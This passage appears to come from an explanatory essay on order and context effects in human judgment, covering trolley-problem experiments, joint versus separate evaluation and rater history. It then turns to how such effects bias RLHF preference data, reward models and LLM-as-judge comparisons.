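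In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same two researchers looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Across all participants, the share rating Push and Switch equally was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did. For Drop and Switch, it was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

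Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the story. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the related theory, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion on it, or the 20% who claimed expertise. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, the share of equal ratings rose from 26% to 56%, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. This difference could be chance, since comparisons between such subgroups are imprecise, but it doesn't support the idea that expertise reduces the order effect.

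The larger sample also shows that transfer goes in both directions. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch was rated 3.2 when judged first and 4.2 when judged second. Push was rated 5.5 when judged first and 5.2 when judged second, a much smaller but statistically significant difference. An experiment with 25 people in each order could easily miss a difference of that size.

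Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. It is the standard philosophical reason for treating Push as worse than Switch. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first, and 46% after seeing Push first. They had apparently adjusted their principles to fit judgments that the order had influenced. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, as 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push first. The effect of order on judgments about particular cases is therefore much better established than any effect on the general principles people endorse afterward.

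Like Gallup's respondents, each participant saw only one order. The figures for Push and Switch imply that at least 21% of people would change whether they rate the two equally if the order changed, but the share could be much higher. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's main criticism of research on framing, which includes order effects, is that comparing different groups can't show how widespread such effects are. They instead tested four kinds of framing on the same people.

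### Experiments without an order effect

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, counterbalanced the order of the two standard trolley cases in a study of 105 Italian students and another of 152 Chinese students. They found no order effect in either study and left order out of their main analyses. In the second study, an unrelated question about an everyday choice separated the two cases, which may have reduced carryover. The samples were also small for detecting an order effect. If support for Switch fell 16 percentage points when it followed Push, as in the experiment that Wiegmann and colleagues review, a comparison of yes-or-no answers would miss the drop about half the time with 152 people and more often with 105.

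Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that order mattered in a series of similar dilemmas but had no major effect in two series of dissimilar ones. Wiegmann and colleagues later reanalyzed the averages for single cases. In one of the dissimilar series, agreement with diverting the trolley fell from 2.9 to 1.5, on a scale from −5 to 5, when two proposals that were more objectionable came first. The other two ratings barely changed, so a test of all three ratings together could miss the drop.

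Both results fit the view that carryover depends on how similar the cases are. Shuffling a varied set of dilemmas may do little harm. However, researchers who study moral principles usually choose cases that differ in only one respect, and carryover seems to be strongest between such cases.

### Asymmetric transfer

Psychologists use the term *asymmetric transfer* when going from A to B has a different effect from going from B to A. *The Problem of Carryover Effects*, a textbook page, gives an example where the effects are probably symmetric and counterbalancing works well. Participants read a list of color names and also name a series of colors, and whichever task comes second benefits from practice or suffers from boredom. By contrast, judging Push first changes the rating of Switch far more than judging Switch first changes the rating of Push.

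Researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s from stress experiments in which the same people perform a task under several conditions. Performance in the unstressed condition can depend on which stress the experiment includes, such as a drug or a night without sleep. People may carry a poor way of doing the task from the stressful session into the unstressed one. If the transfer is asymmetric, a balanced design can show an effect where there is none or make a benefit look like a harm.

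The crossover estimate, τ − λ/2, has the opposite sign from a positive first-impression gap τ when λ, the difference between the two carryovers, is more than 2τ. This happened for the concert hall and the budgeted plan. In Troop and Lagnado's first study, τ is 25.1 and λ is −5.6 − (−14.5) = 8.9, well below the 50.2 needed to reverse the ranking of the two patients. The trolley averages also keep Switch above Push. In these experiments, asymmetric transfer did not reverse rankings, but it did move labile cases across the line between approval and disapproval.

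Troop and Lagnado conclude that reversing the order won't always deal with unexpected effects. They point out that randomizing the order of two cases creates four conditions, as in a split-ballot poll. Researchers can report all four from data they already have.

### Is the later judgment better informed?

Someone who has just read about sailors drawing lots knows that the captain and the mate had a fairer option than killing the apprentice in his sleep, so that reader's harsher verdict may be a better one. On this view, order effects arise partly because people learn from the first case, and it would be a mistake to treat them as errors.

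*Moral preference reversals* offers some support, with six studies and 719 participants. People who judged one case at a time rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. The ranking reversed when people saw both cases together, presumably because they could more easily take the number of lives saved into account when they had another number to compare it with.

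But the learning view doesn't justify using the counterbalanced average. If second judgments are better informed, the best estimates for the two patients are 43.4 and 27.2, and averaging gives half the weight to less informed first judgments.

The philosophers are a problem for this view because most of them knew the trolley problem well, so reading Push can hardly have taught them anything new about Switch, though it could still have reminded them of something. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assumed that philosophers would not endorse such influences on reflection, but they accept that the effects may be rational under some interpretation.

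A cleaner test is to ask everyone the same question after they have read both cases, because both groups then have the same information. Participants answered the question about double effect at that point. The 16-point difference in 2012 looks like more than learning. There was no such difference in 2015, as we would expect if learning explained the order effect. But the 2015 participants had answered two unrelated dilemmas in between, so the influence of the order may just have faded.

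Researchers could also let people revise their first answer. If people learn something important about the MS case from the depression case, those who rated the MS application first, at 57.9 on average, should lower their ratings toward 43.4 once they have seen both. If they keep their original ratings, the learning view becomes much less plausible.

### Consistency or salience

Troop and Lagnado compare two explanations for order effects. According to the *consistency* explanation, people match their second answer to their first to avoid looking biased or careless. Whichever case comes second should then be judged more like the first. According to the *salience* explanation, one case draws attention to a consideration that people would otherwise overlook in the other. This can shift judgments of only one of the cases, and in either direction.

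People rated the MS case lower after the depression case, which fits the consistency explanation. Its defenders can say the stable cases were too clear-cut to leave room for adjustment. But ratings of the apprentice case moved away from those of the captain case, the opposite of what a desire for consistency should produce.

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell explain order effects more favorably, as evidence of moral reasoning. They argue that people notice no relevant difference between two cases and infer that they should judge them alike. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, object that none of the experiments tested this and that other explanations have direct evidence. For example, people may update their beliefs after the first case, or carry over its causal structure to the second. They also note that order shifted the rating of Switch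 by only about half a point on a seven-point scale in the 2012 study, although the shift in 2015 was a full point.

The salience explanation fits the pattern of the legal results better, but Troop and Lagnado's direct tests gave it little support. In Study 3, the prosecutor told some jurors that the sailors could have drawn lots. Of these jurors, 75% convicted, not significantly more than the 71% who convicted without hearing this argument. In Study 4, 114 students judged the apprentice case either alone or after discussing it in groups of up to six, which should have helped them think of a lottery. The conviction rate was 72% either way. In Study 5, with 200 participants, the prosecutor told the true story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving crew did draw lots. The conviction rate was 68%, compared with 63% after a neutral speech.

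Study 5 is weaker evidence against salience than it looks. Afterward, 37% of those who heard about the *Essex* mentioned a fairer way of choosing the victim, compared with 9% of the others, so the story raised awareness by 28 percentage points. Judging the captain case raised convictions by 21 points in Study 3. If judging that case makes everyone aware of a fairer method, it raises awareness by 91 points, and a proportional effect of the *Essex* story on convictions would be about 6 points. The actual increase was 5, and a study of 200 people can't reliably detect an effect that small. Troop and Lagnado acknowledge that too few participants may have taken in the point.

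Ambiguity may explain which case's judgments change with order. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) describes a proposal that an unambiguous case influences judgments of an ambiguous one but not the reverse. In Push there is clearly no way to save the five without killing the one, whereas in Switch the diverted trolley might conceivably stop in time. Leloup and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they asked how wrong an action was and how much punishment it deserved. Question order affected only the punishment judgments, which they consider more ambiguous.

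These explanations would justify different weights, and none supports giving half the weight to each order. If second answers reflect a desire to look consistent, they are influenced by something unrelated to the merits of the case, so all the weight should go to the empty history, which gives 57.9 for the MS application. If second answers reflect a relevant point that people had overlooked, the weight should go to histories that include it, which gives 43.4 for the MS case after the depression case and 36.2 for the apprentice case after the captain case. If people are reasoning their way to a consistent view, neither position is enough, because they gave their first answer before they could compare the cases. The researcher would need the answers they settle on after seeing both.

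A court can't average over orders. Troop and Lagnado note that cases reach the courts in an essentially random order and that later courts tend to follow earlier decisions. If the participants in Study 1 had been the judges and the MS patient had applied first, a majority would have granted his application and then refused the depressed patient's. If the depressed patient had applied first, a majority would have refused both.

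## Experiments: one item per person

A court has to decide one case after another, but a researcher can ask each person about only one case. In this fresh-rater design, every rating is made with an empty history, so the mean rating of *x* estimates f(*x*, ∅). Fatigue and carryover from other items in the study can't affect this mean.

A fresh-rater study can't show whether f(*x*, ∅) is a history-free judgment, because it includes no ratings made under another history. Its participants also read instructions, use a response scale and remember their lives before the study, all of which can influence a rating.

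### Why 9 can seem larger than 221

Birnbaum (1999), in *How to Show That 9 > 221*, asked people to rate how large a number was on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated only the number 9, and another rated only 221. The mean rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, although presumably nobody in either group thought 9 was larger than 221.

Birnbaum's explanation is that people compare each number with the numbers it brings to mind. People who see 9 think of single-digit numbers, and 9 is the largest of these. People who see 221 think of three-digit numbers, most of which are larger. Similarly, people who read only the village library plan may compare it with other libraries, while people who read only the concert hall plan may compare it with other concert halls. The difference between the two mean scores would then be weak evidence of which plan people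 think is better.

The argument draws on *range-frequency theory*, developed by Allen Parducci. According to this theory, a rating depends on where an item falls between the lowest and highest values in its comparison set, and on how much of the set it exceeds. If both count equally,

rating = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (share of the set below the item),

where everything runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two sets of numbers both run from 100 to 1,000. The first contains mostly small numbers, so 450 exceeds 70% of them. The second contains mostly large numbers, so 550 exceeds only 30%. The rating of 450 is then ½ × 0.39 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.54, and the rating of 550 is ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.40.

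Birnbaum found a reversal like this in an experiment published in 1974. Participants judged numbers from nine different distributions, and the number 450 got a higher rating in one context than 550 did in another. Mean ratings from different contexts therefore may not even preserve the order of people's subjective values.

The theory still allows each number to have a stable subjective value. Birnbaum used the ratings from all nine distributions to estimate a single underlying scale, which was nearly proportional to the numbers. This required deliberately varying the context and fitting a model of its effects, because fresh raters alone would not have provided enough information.

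### The response scale

*Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simpler explanation for the result with 9 and 221. Birnbaum's participants used numbers to rate numbers, so some may have thought the instructions described the numbers 1 and 10 themselves as very small and very large, which would make 9 a large number. This misunderstanding would not raise the rating of 221, which is outside the scale.

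They repeated the experiment with the original scale and two alternatives, a slider without numbers and a scale from 1 to 1,000. Each person rated one number.

| Experiment and scale | Mean for 9 | Mean for 221 |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 1 to 10 | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| First experiment, slider (recorded as 1 to 10) | 2.61 | 3.79 |
| Second experiment, 1 to 10 | 6.03 | 4.31 |
| Second experiment, 1 to 1,000 | 29 | 218 |

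In both experiments, Birnbaum's result appears with the original scale and reverses with each of the others. In the first experiment, 60 of the 110 people who rated 9 on the original scale gave it exactly a 9. The overall mean was 6.10, so the other 50 must have averaged about 2.6, which matches the slider group and is well below the mean of 4.51 for 221. The people who answered "9" therefore entirely account for 9 having a higher mean than 221. Many people also answered "9" in further variants, but only the original instructions led enough people to do so to raise the mean for 9 above the mean for 221.

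Two other experiments support Birnbaum's general warning. Both used the slider, so participants could not confuse the scale with the numbers they were rating. In one, with 346 people, 9 received an average rating of 2.43 and 009 received 1.94, presumably because the leading zeros led people to compare it with three-digit numbers. In the other, with 527 people, −2 averaged 2.37 and 2 averaged 1.58. People who rate −2 have to consider negative numbers, and −2 is fairly high among those.

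The evidence is modest for the first effect (p = 0.024) and much clearer for the second (p < 0.001). Overlooking the minus sign can't explain it, since that would make the two ratings equal. So different items can bring different comparison sets to mind and reverse an order that everybody knows, although 9 and 221 turned out to be a poor example. Leong and colleagues point out that it isn't always obvious in advance which items will do this.

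### What fresh raters already know

Background information can change a fresh rater's judgment as much as the scale can. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam. Some also learned that the average score was 1,250, and others learned that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

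| Information about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Every mean in the table is a fresh-rater mean. Going from the lowest score to the highest raises the rating by 0.7 points if students know nothing about the exam, and by 5.3 points if they know the range. The students who know the range are better informed, so their ratings may be more useful. But f(*x*, ∅) has a definite value only once the researcher specifies what raters know about the exam.

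*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* proposes that asking people to name a price makes them think of standards from outside the study, such as the market price of similar goods. Asking Marta how much money the library deserves might therefore put her in a different context from asking her for a score out of 10.

People who answer identical questionnaires still arrive with different histories. One rater may have just visited an excellent library, and another may have just read about a library closing. Random assignment makes these experiences equally common among the people who rate each item, apart from chance differences. Each item's mean rating is still an average over people with different experiences, and the mix depends on whom the researcher recruits and when. A survey with the same design could give a different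 result the week after a scandal over library spending.

### Separate and joint evaluation

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) describes an experiment in which fresh raters and people who could compare the items ranked them in opposite orders. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary and say how much they would pay. Some saw only one of two dictionaries. Others saw both before pricing either, as Marta would if she leafed through the whole pile before scoring.

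| | A: 10,000 entries, like new | B: 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Each student sees one | $24 | $20 |
| Each student sees both | $19 | $27 |

A leads by $4 with the empty history, and B leads by $8 with the comparative history. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of prices from each condition, B would lead by $2. A would lead only if more than two-thirds of the prices came from students who saw a single dictionary.

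By itself, the $4 lead could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change between conditions is highly significant. In another experiment, students set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and one who had written more programs in a fictional computer language. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 if that candidate had the better grades and $26,800 if that candidate had more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. The separate offers clearly differ, but the $2,000 gap between the joint offers could be chance.

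Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. The cover therefore matters more when students see one dictionary, and the number of entries matters more when they see two together.

If this is right, giving fresh raters the missing knowledge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% instead of 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 instead of 5). Without more information, students who saw only one player would pay $212 for the better-sounding one and $256 for the larger one, while those who saw both would pay $228 and $204. Hsee told a second group that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students would pay more for the better-sounding player whether they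 saw one player ($222 versus $177) or both ($222 versus $186).

Leong and colleagues mention a related explanation. People can learn what is typical from the options they see, so seeing a second dictionary may change someone's beliefs about dictionaries in general. The prices could then reverse without any change in what the person values.

The results for the CD players suggest that joint evaluation is better informed, and so does a case from Hsee (1998). People valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. The fresh raters' ranking is hard to defend because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one.

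The result for separate judgments seems robust. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, recruited 403 people to repeat three studies from Hsee's 1998 paper. In all three, the lesser option got higher ratings when each person saw only one option. When people saw both, their preference for the better option was weaker than in the original studies, and in one study it could have been due to chance.

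But comparison can also mislead people. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, describes a buyer who wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar seems to qualify next to a very cheap Kia, but not when the buyer considers it alone, so it may lose its appeal once the buyer has chosen it and stopped thinking about the Kia. Jian claims only that separate judgments avoid this particular error. *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* similarly calls it "far too simple" to conclude that joint evaluation is more reliable because it offers more information.

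### When each design fits

Some psychologists have treated experiments with one condition per person as the standard for judging all other designs. In *Within-Subjects Designs*, Greenwald (1976) argues against this because a single condition is itself a context. Suppose a researcher measures how quickly people react to a signal that always comes half a second after a warning. Over repeated trials, people learn to be ready at that moment. Using only the first trial would avoid this, but people are still warming up then, which Greenwald describes as an effect of having no context.

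He proposes that an experiment's context should resemble the one where the researcher wants to apply the result. For instance, newspaper readers often see several opinion columns together, so it may be better to study how a writer's credibility affects persuasion by showing each participant columns from both trusted and distrusted writers. But a patient with a phobia doesn't normally get several rival therapies, so an experiment should give each patient only one.

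By this criterion, fresh raters are suitable if villagers will vote on the library plan by itself. If the village has to choose between a library and a concert hall, raters should see both plans. If a foundation's reviewers will read forty proposals in a row, so should the raters. Hsee and colleagues point out that most real decisions fall somewhere between joint and separate evaluation. A home buyer who sees one house at a time still remembers the earlier ones. Shuffled ratings also fall between the two, so neither fresh raters nor a side-by-side comparison reproduces them exactly.

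Children usually watch a mixture of television programs, so an experiment on violent television would be more realistic if each child saw several. But a violent program might still affect how a child plays after the next program, which would make it hard to separate the programs' effects. Greenwald accepts that a researcher might therefore prefer to show each child only one.

The criterion is also hard to apply if people choose in one context and live with the result in another. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people often compare options when choosing but later experience only the one they chose, and so mispredict how happy it will make them. FORRT's catalog of replications, under *Distinction Bias*, lists a 2021 replication with mixed results. People who compared book sales of 80 and 160 copies did overestimate how much the difference would affect their happiness,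 as in the original study. If villagers will choose between a library and a concert hall but use only the one they build, a researcher has to decide whether to predict their choice or their later satisfaction.

### Rankings that no one observes

Fresh-rater designs cost more than the extra recruits needed for the same number of ratings. When each person rates every item, a generous person's scores are high for all of them, and this generosity cancels when the researcher compares two items. With fresh raters, it doesn't cancel. If scores vary equally for all items and there are no order effects, comparing *k* items with the same precision requires

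*k* / (1 − ρ)

times as many people, where ρ is the correlation between one person's scores for two items. For three items and a correlation of 0.5, this is six times as many.

More people can't solve another problem, which is that no one in the study judges two items. The researcher learns how scores for A and scores for B vary across the population, but not which scores belong to the same person. Consider two possible populations, each made up of three equally large groups:

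| Group | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 4, B 3 | A 4, B 5 |
| 2 | A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 7 |
| 3 | A 8, B 7 | A 8, B 3 |

In both populations, A's scores are split equally among 4, 6 and 8, and B's among 3, 5 and 7. If each person rated only one item, the expected means would be 6 for A and 5 for B in either population. But everyone in the first population scores A higher, while two-thirds of the second score B higher. Gallup's polls asked each person about both Clinton and Gore, so they recorded pairs of answers, though each person answered in only one order.

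If each fresh rater chooses between two items instead, the researcher observes one preference per person but still no one's full ranking. A cycle in the majority choices could come from people with different stable rankings, as in Condorcet's paradox. It could also arise if different pairs give people different information about what is typical. Leong and colleagues cite work showing that inferences from such information can lead to cycles even if a person's underlying preferences are always transitive. So the choice shares can break the triangle inequality even though every pair has the same empty history. To find out whether one person's choices form a cycle, the researcher has to ask that person about at least three pairs, and by the second pair the history is no longer empty.

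## Systems in use: training data and machine judges

AI companies collect choices between pairs of responses on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a rater reads a request and two responses from a language model and picks the better one. The company uses these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives each response a score. The most common rule, the Bradley-Terry model, predicts that a rater will pick response *a* over response *b* with probability 1 / (1 + exp[u(*b*) − u(*a*)]), where u is the score. The company then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. A reward model is therefore an estimated approval function, which usually takes only the request and the response as input, not the rater's history. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the datasets open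 to outside researchers usually don't record what raters saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

### A learner that can't see the history

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this kind of information *hidden context*. It affects the rater's choice, but the reward model doesn't receive it. Their examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and which of two goals the rater had in mind. They imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. A rater's history also fits this definition.

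In their model, a response *a* has a value u(*a*, *z*) that depends on the hidden context *z*, and the rater picks whichever response has the higher value. Over all contexts, raters pick *a* over *b* with some share p(*a*, *b*). The reward model must still give *a* a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, the scores rank the *n* responses by their *Borda count*,

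BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ_b p(*a*, *b*).

This is the average share of comparisons that *a* wins, where *a* against itself counts as one half.

When the scores fit the data as well as possible, the win rates they predict for each response add up to the same total as the rates the raters produced, apart from a small correction that doesn't affect the ranking. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so it must also have a higher average win rate. This argument depends only on the shares, so it still holds if every pair has its own mixture of histories.

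For example, suppose a company compares three answers to the same question. A is the shortest but contains a small error. B and C are both accurate, and C is longer than B. Raters who have just read several rambling answers value brevity and rank the three A, B, C. Raters who have just caught a false statement check the facts and rank the three B, C, A. Both groups prefer B to C, but whether they prefer A to the other two depends on what they had just read.

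| Answers in the data | Share of choices after rambling answers | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| A, B, C | 70% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| A, B | 60% | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |

In the first row, 60% of choices favor A over B and 60% favor A over C, but the reward model ranks B first because B always beats C. A ranks first if the company happens to show more rambling answers, as in the second row, or leaves C out of the data, as in the third. The judgment after each history is the same in every row. A would also rank first if the company kept C but made nearly all the comparisons between A and B.

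Asking for ratings instead of choices can also change the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained by ordinary regression on ratings approaches the average value over hidden contexts. When the hidden context is the history, that average is the shuffled mean M(*x*). Suppose A scores 7 after the rambling answers and 2 after the false statement, while B always scores 6 and C always 5. If 70% of ratings follow rambling answers, A's mean is 5.5, so B comes first. The reward model in the second row, trained on choices made after the same histories, puts A first.

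The theorem assumes that the order in which the rater sees the two responses doesn't matter. If it does matter and the company randomizes it, the order becomes one more hidden context, and p(*a*, *b*) is the average over both orders.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters looked for helpful responses and others for harmless ones. With this method, they found the responses on which the two goals conflicted, although the training data didn't specify which goal applied to each comparison. In a dataset with order effects, a wide range would similarly suggest that a hidden factor affects the ratings, but the company couldn't tell from the range whether that factor was the rater's history, identity or goal.

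### Cycles in the training data

A reward model gives each item a single score, so its preferences can't form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward model can match every majority choice if and only if those choices contain no cycle.

In Marta's cycle after the warm-up proposals, for example, she picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. The Borda counts are 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C. A reward model trained on her choices would rank the proposals A-B-C, and someone who saw only its scores couldn't tell that she usually prefers C to A.

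Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three people each rank the responses at random, using a distribution from a family that includes the one where all rankings are equally likely. Real raters agree on more than this, since nearly all of them will put a nonsensical response last. The theorem is also only about whether any cycle exists, and cycles can exist but be rare. Si's snack data, for instance, contained about 27 cycles of three snacks, although only 4% of the sets of three formed one.

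Nash learning from human feedback instead estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another separately for each pair, so it can represent a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that the resulting language model will vary its responses exactly when no response beats all the others by a majority. The method preserves more of the raters' choices than a single score does, but each probability is still an average over the histories that the raters happened to have.

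### Do ratings record stable preferences?

These averages matter mainly because raters' preferences vary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a genuine preference. People may answer without having any opinion, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*. They may also *construct* a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Other ratings reflect a problem with the task, such as a careless reading. Ghafouri and colleagues want companies to check for these problems before deciding how to combine ratings.

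The evidence comes from two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person sometimes rated identical or very similar content more than once. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, which consisted of "Hello" and a friendly greeting. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

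Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. Because they chose only inconsistent ratings, these figures don't show how common either problem is among ratings in general.

An annotator who rates the same exchange twice has seen different material before each rating, so order effects could explain some of the inconsistency, as could inattention or a change of mind. Separating these explanations requires varying what people see beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a check for order effects, but their main experiments test only repetition and rewording. They add that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so nobody can run even the simplest check on them.

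The inconsistency may affect which requests count as harmful. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results toward permissiveness. However, someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce the same pattern. Removing annotators at random would also change some majority verdicts.

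Ghafouri and colleagues accept some mixtures. They consider picking A over B in 75% of contexts a measurable weak preference, and they think training on it can be reasonable. But they worry that the same 75% could come from someone with no opinion, or from a feature the model shouldn't learn, such as presentation order, and the percentage alone can't distinguish between these cases.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that what people learn beforehand can change the preferences they record. Participants compared short routes that a vehicle took through a simple game. One route might collect more points in the clip, while the other showed better decisions. Participants mostly judged by whichever criterion the researchers had trained them to use, points or the quality of the decisions, even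 though the rules for earning points were the same. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but it was significant only in some settings. When trained participants moved to a new game, the training no longer worked, possibly because it had tired them out. Because training is part of a rater's history, the experiment measures an effect of history, but not of presentation order.

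### A proposed audit of raters' states

Some RLHF raters read about violence, abuse or suicide, and the effects may last longer than one comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained distress could make raters favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a rater in state *s* prefers one response with probability pₛ, the reward model learns from the average of pₛ over the states that occur in the data. This average is again a mixture, but over rater states instead of the histories that produced them.

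If a fraction *f* of choices come from raters in a distressed state, and this state raises the probability of picking the supportive response by δ, that response's average win rate rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a supportive response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Adding raters won't remove those 3 points, even if the raters' states are independent. Shuffling won't either, because it only spreads the distressed choices evenly over the comparisons.

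Shared working conditions also make the 3-point shift harder to detect, though they don't change its size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Training the language model could magnify the shift. A shift from 50% to 53% raises the fitted difference between the two scores by 0.12. In an idealized version of RLHF, this multiplies the odds that the language model produces the supportive response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

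All of these values are hypothetical, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't measured any such effect in RLHF data. They acknowledge that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review disturbing material, and that little of it directly concerns people who compare responses. They propose looking for choices that drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would be less plausible if no drift remained after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and language model. The most direct test is whether the preference for supportive responses grows with exposure, but only the companies and their contractors have the records needed. Outsiders can examine the responses of finished models, but a company may have made its model more supportive for unrelated reasons.

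### Order effects among human annotators

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether annotators favored the answer shown on the left. Annotators compared two versions of a chatbot's answer that contained the same advertisement in different places, and answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. A computer randomized which version appeared on the left. When annotators didn't call a tie, they picked the left version 50.8% of the time on average if the advertisement had a "sponsored" label, and 50.9% if it didn't. For overall preference, the estimated advantage of the left side was too small to distinguish from zero.

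Presentation order may therefore have had no effect on human annotators in this task, or its effects may have gone in opposite directions for different pairs. The data can't show which, because each comparison has only one human judgment per question. Ai and colleagues also used the data to train their own judge, based on the language model Qwen3-8B. To enlarge the training set, they added copies of the comparisons with the two versions swapped and the answers reversed. This assumes that each annotator would have chosen the same version in the other order.

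Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did collect human judgments in both orders, from 20 graduate-level annotators. The two judgments differed for 14.5% of pairs whose answers clearly differed in quality and 33.2% of pairs whose answers were similar in quality. To stop people from relying on memory, they gave the two orders to different annotators. Their figures therefore combine order effects with ordinary disagreement between people, as Gallup's do. Neither study measures how earlier comparisons affect later ones, an effect Mathur and colleagues measured in online workers doing simpler tasks.

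### Machine judges

Researchers and companies increasingly use a language model as the judge. Each query can start with no memory of earlier comparisons, so a researcher can show the same model A before B in one query and B before A in another, and observe its judgment under both orders. This is impossible with a person who remembers the first comparison.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, confirmed that reversing the order can itself change a verdict. They set four small open models to always produce their most probable output. Repeating 100 comparisons in the original order changed no verdicts, while reversing the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model.

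If a judge gives a numerical score, it is possible to separate the effect of order from that of content. Let *c* be the response that people preferred and *r* the other response, and let s(*c*, *r*) be the judge's score when *c* comes first. A positive score means that the judge picks the first response. Then

content part = ½[s(*c*, *r*) − s(*r*, *c*)],

order part = ½[s(*c*, *r*) + s(*r*, *c*)].

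Suppose the judge's score is 2.0 when *c* comes first and 0.4 when *r* comes first. The content part is 0.8 and the order part is 1.2. The content part favors *c*, but it is smaller than the order part, so the judge picks the first response both times.

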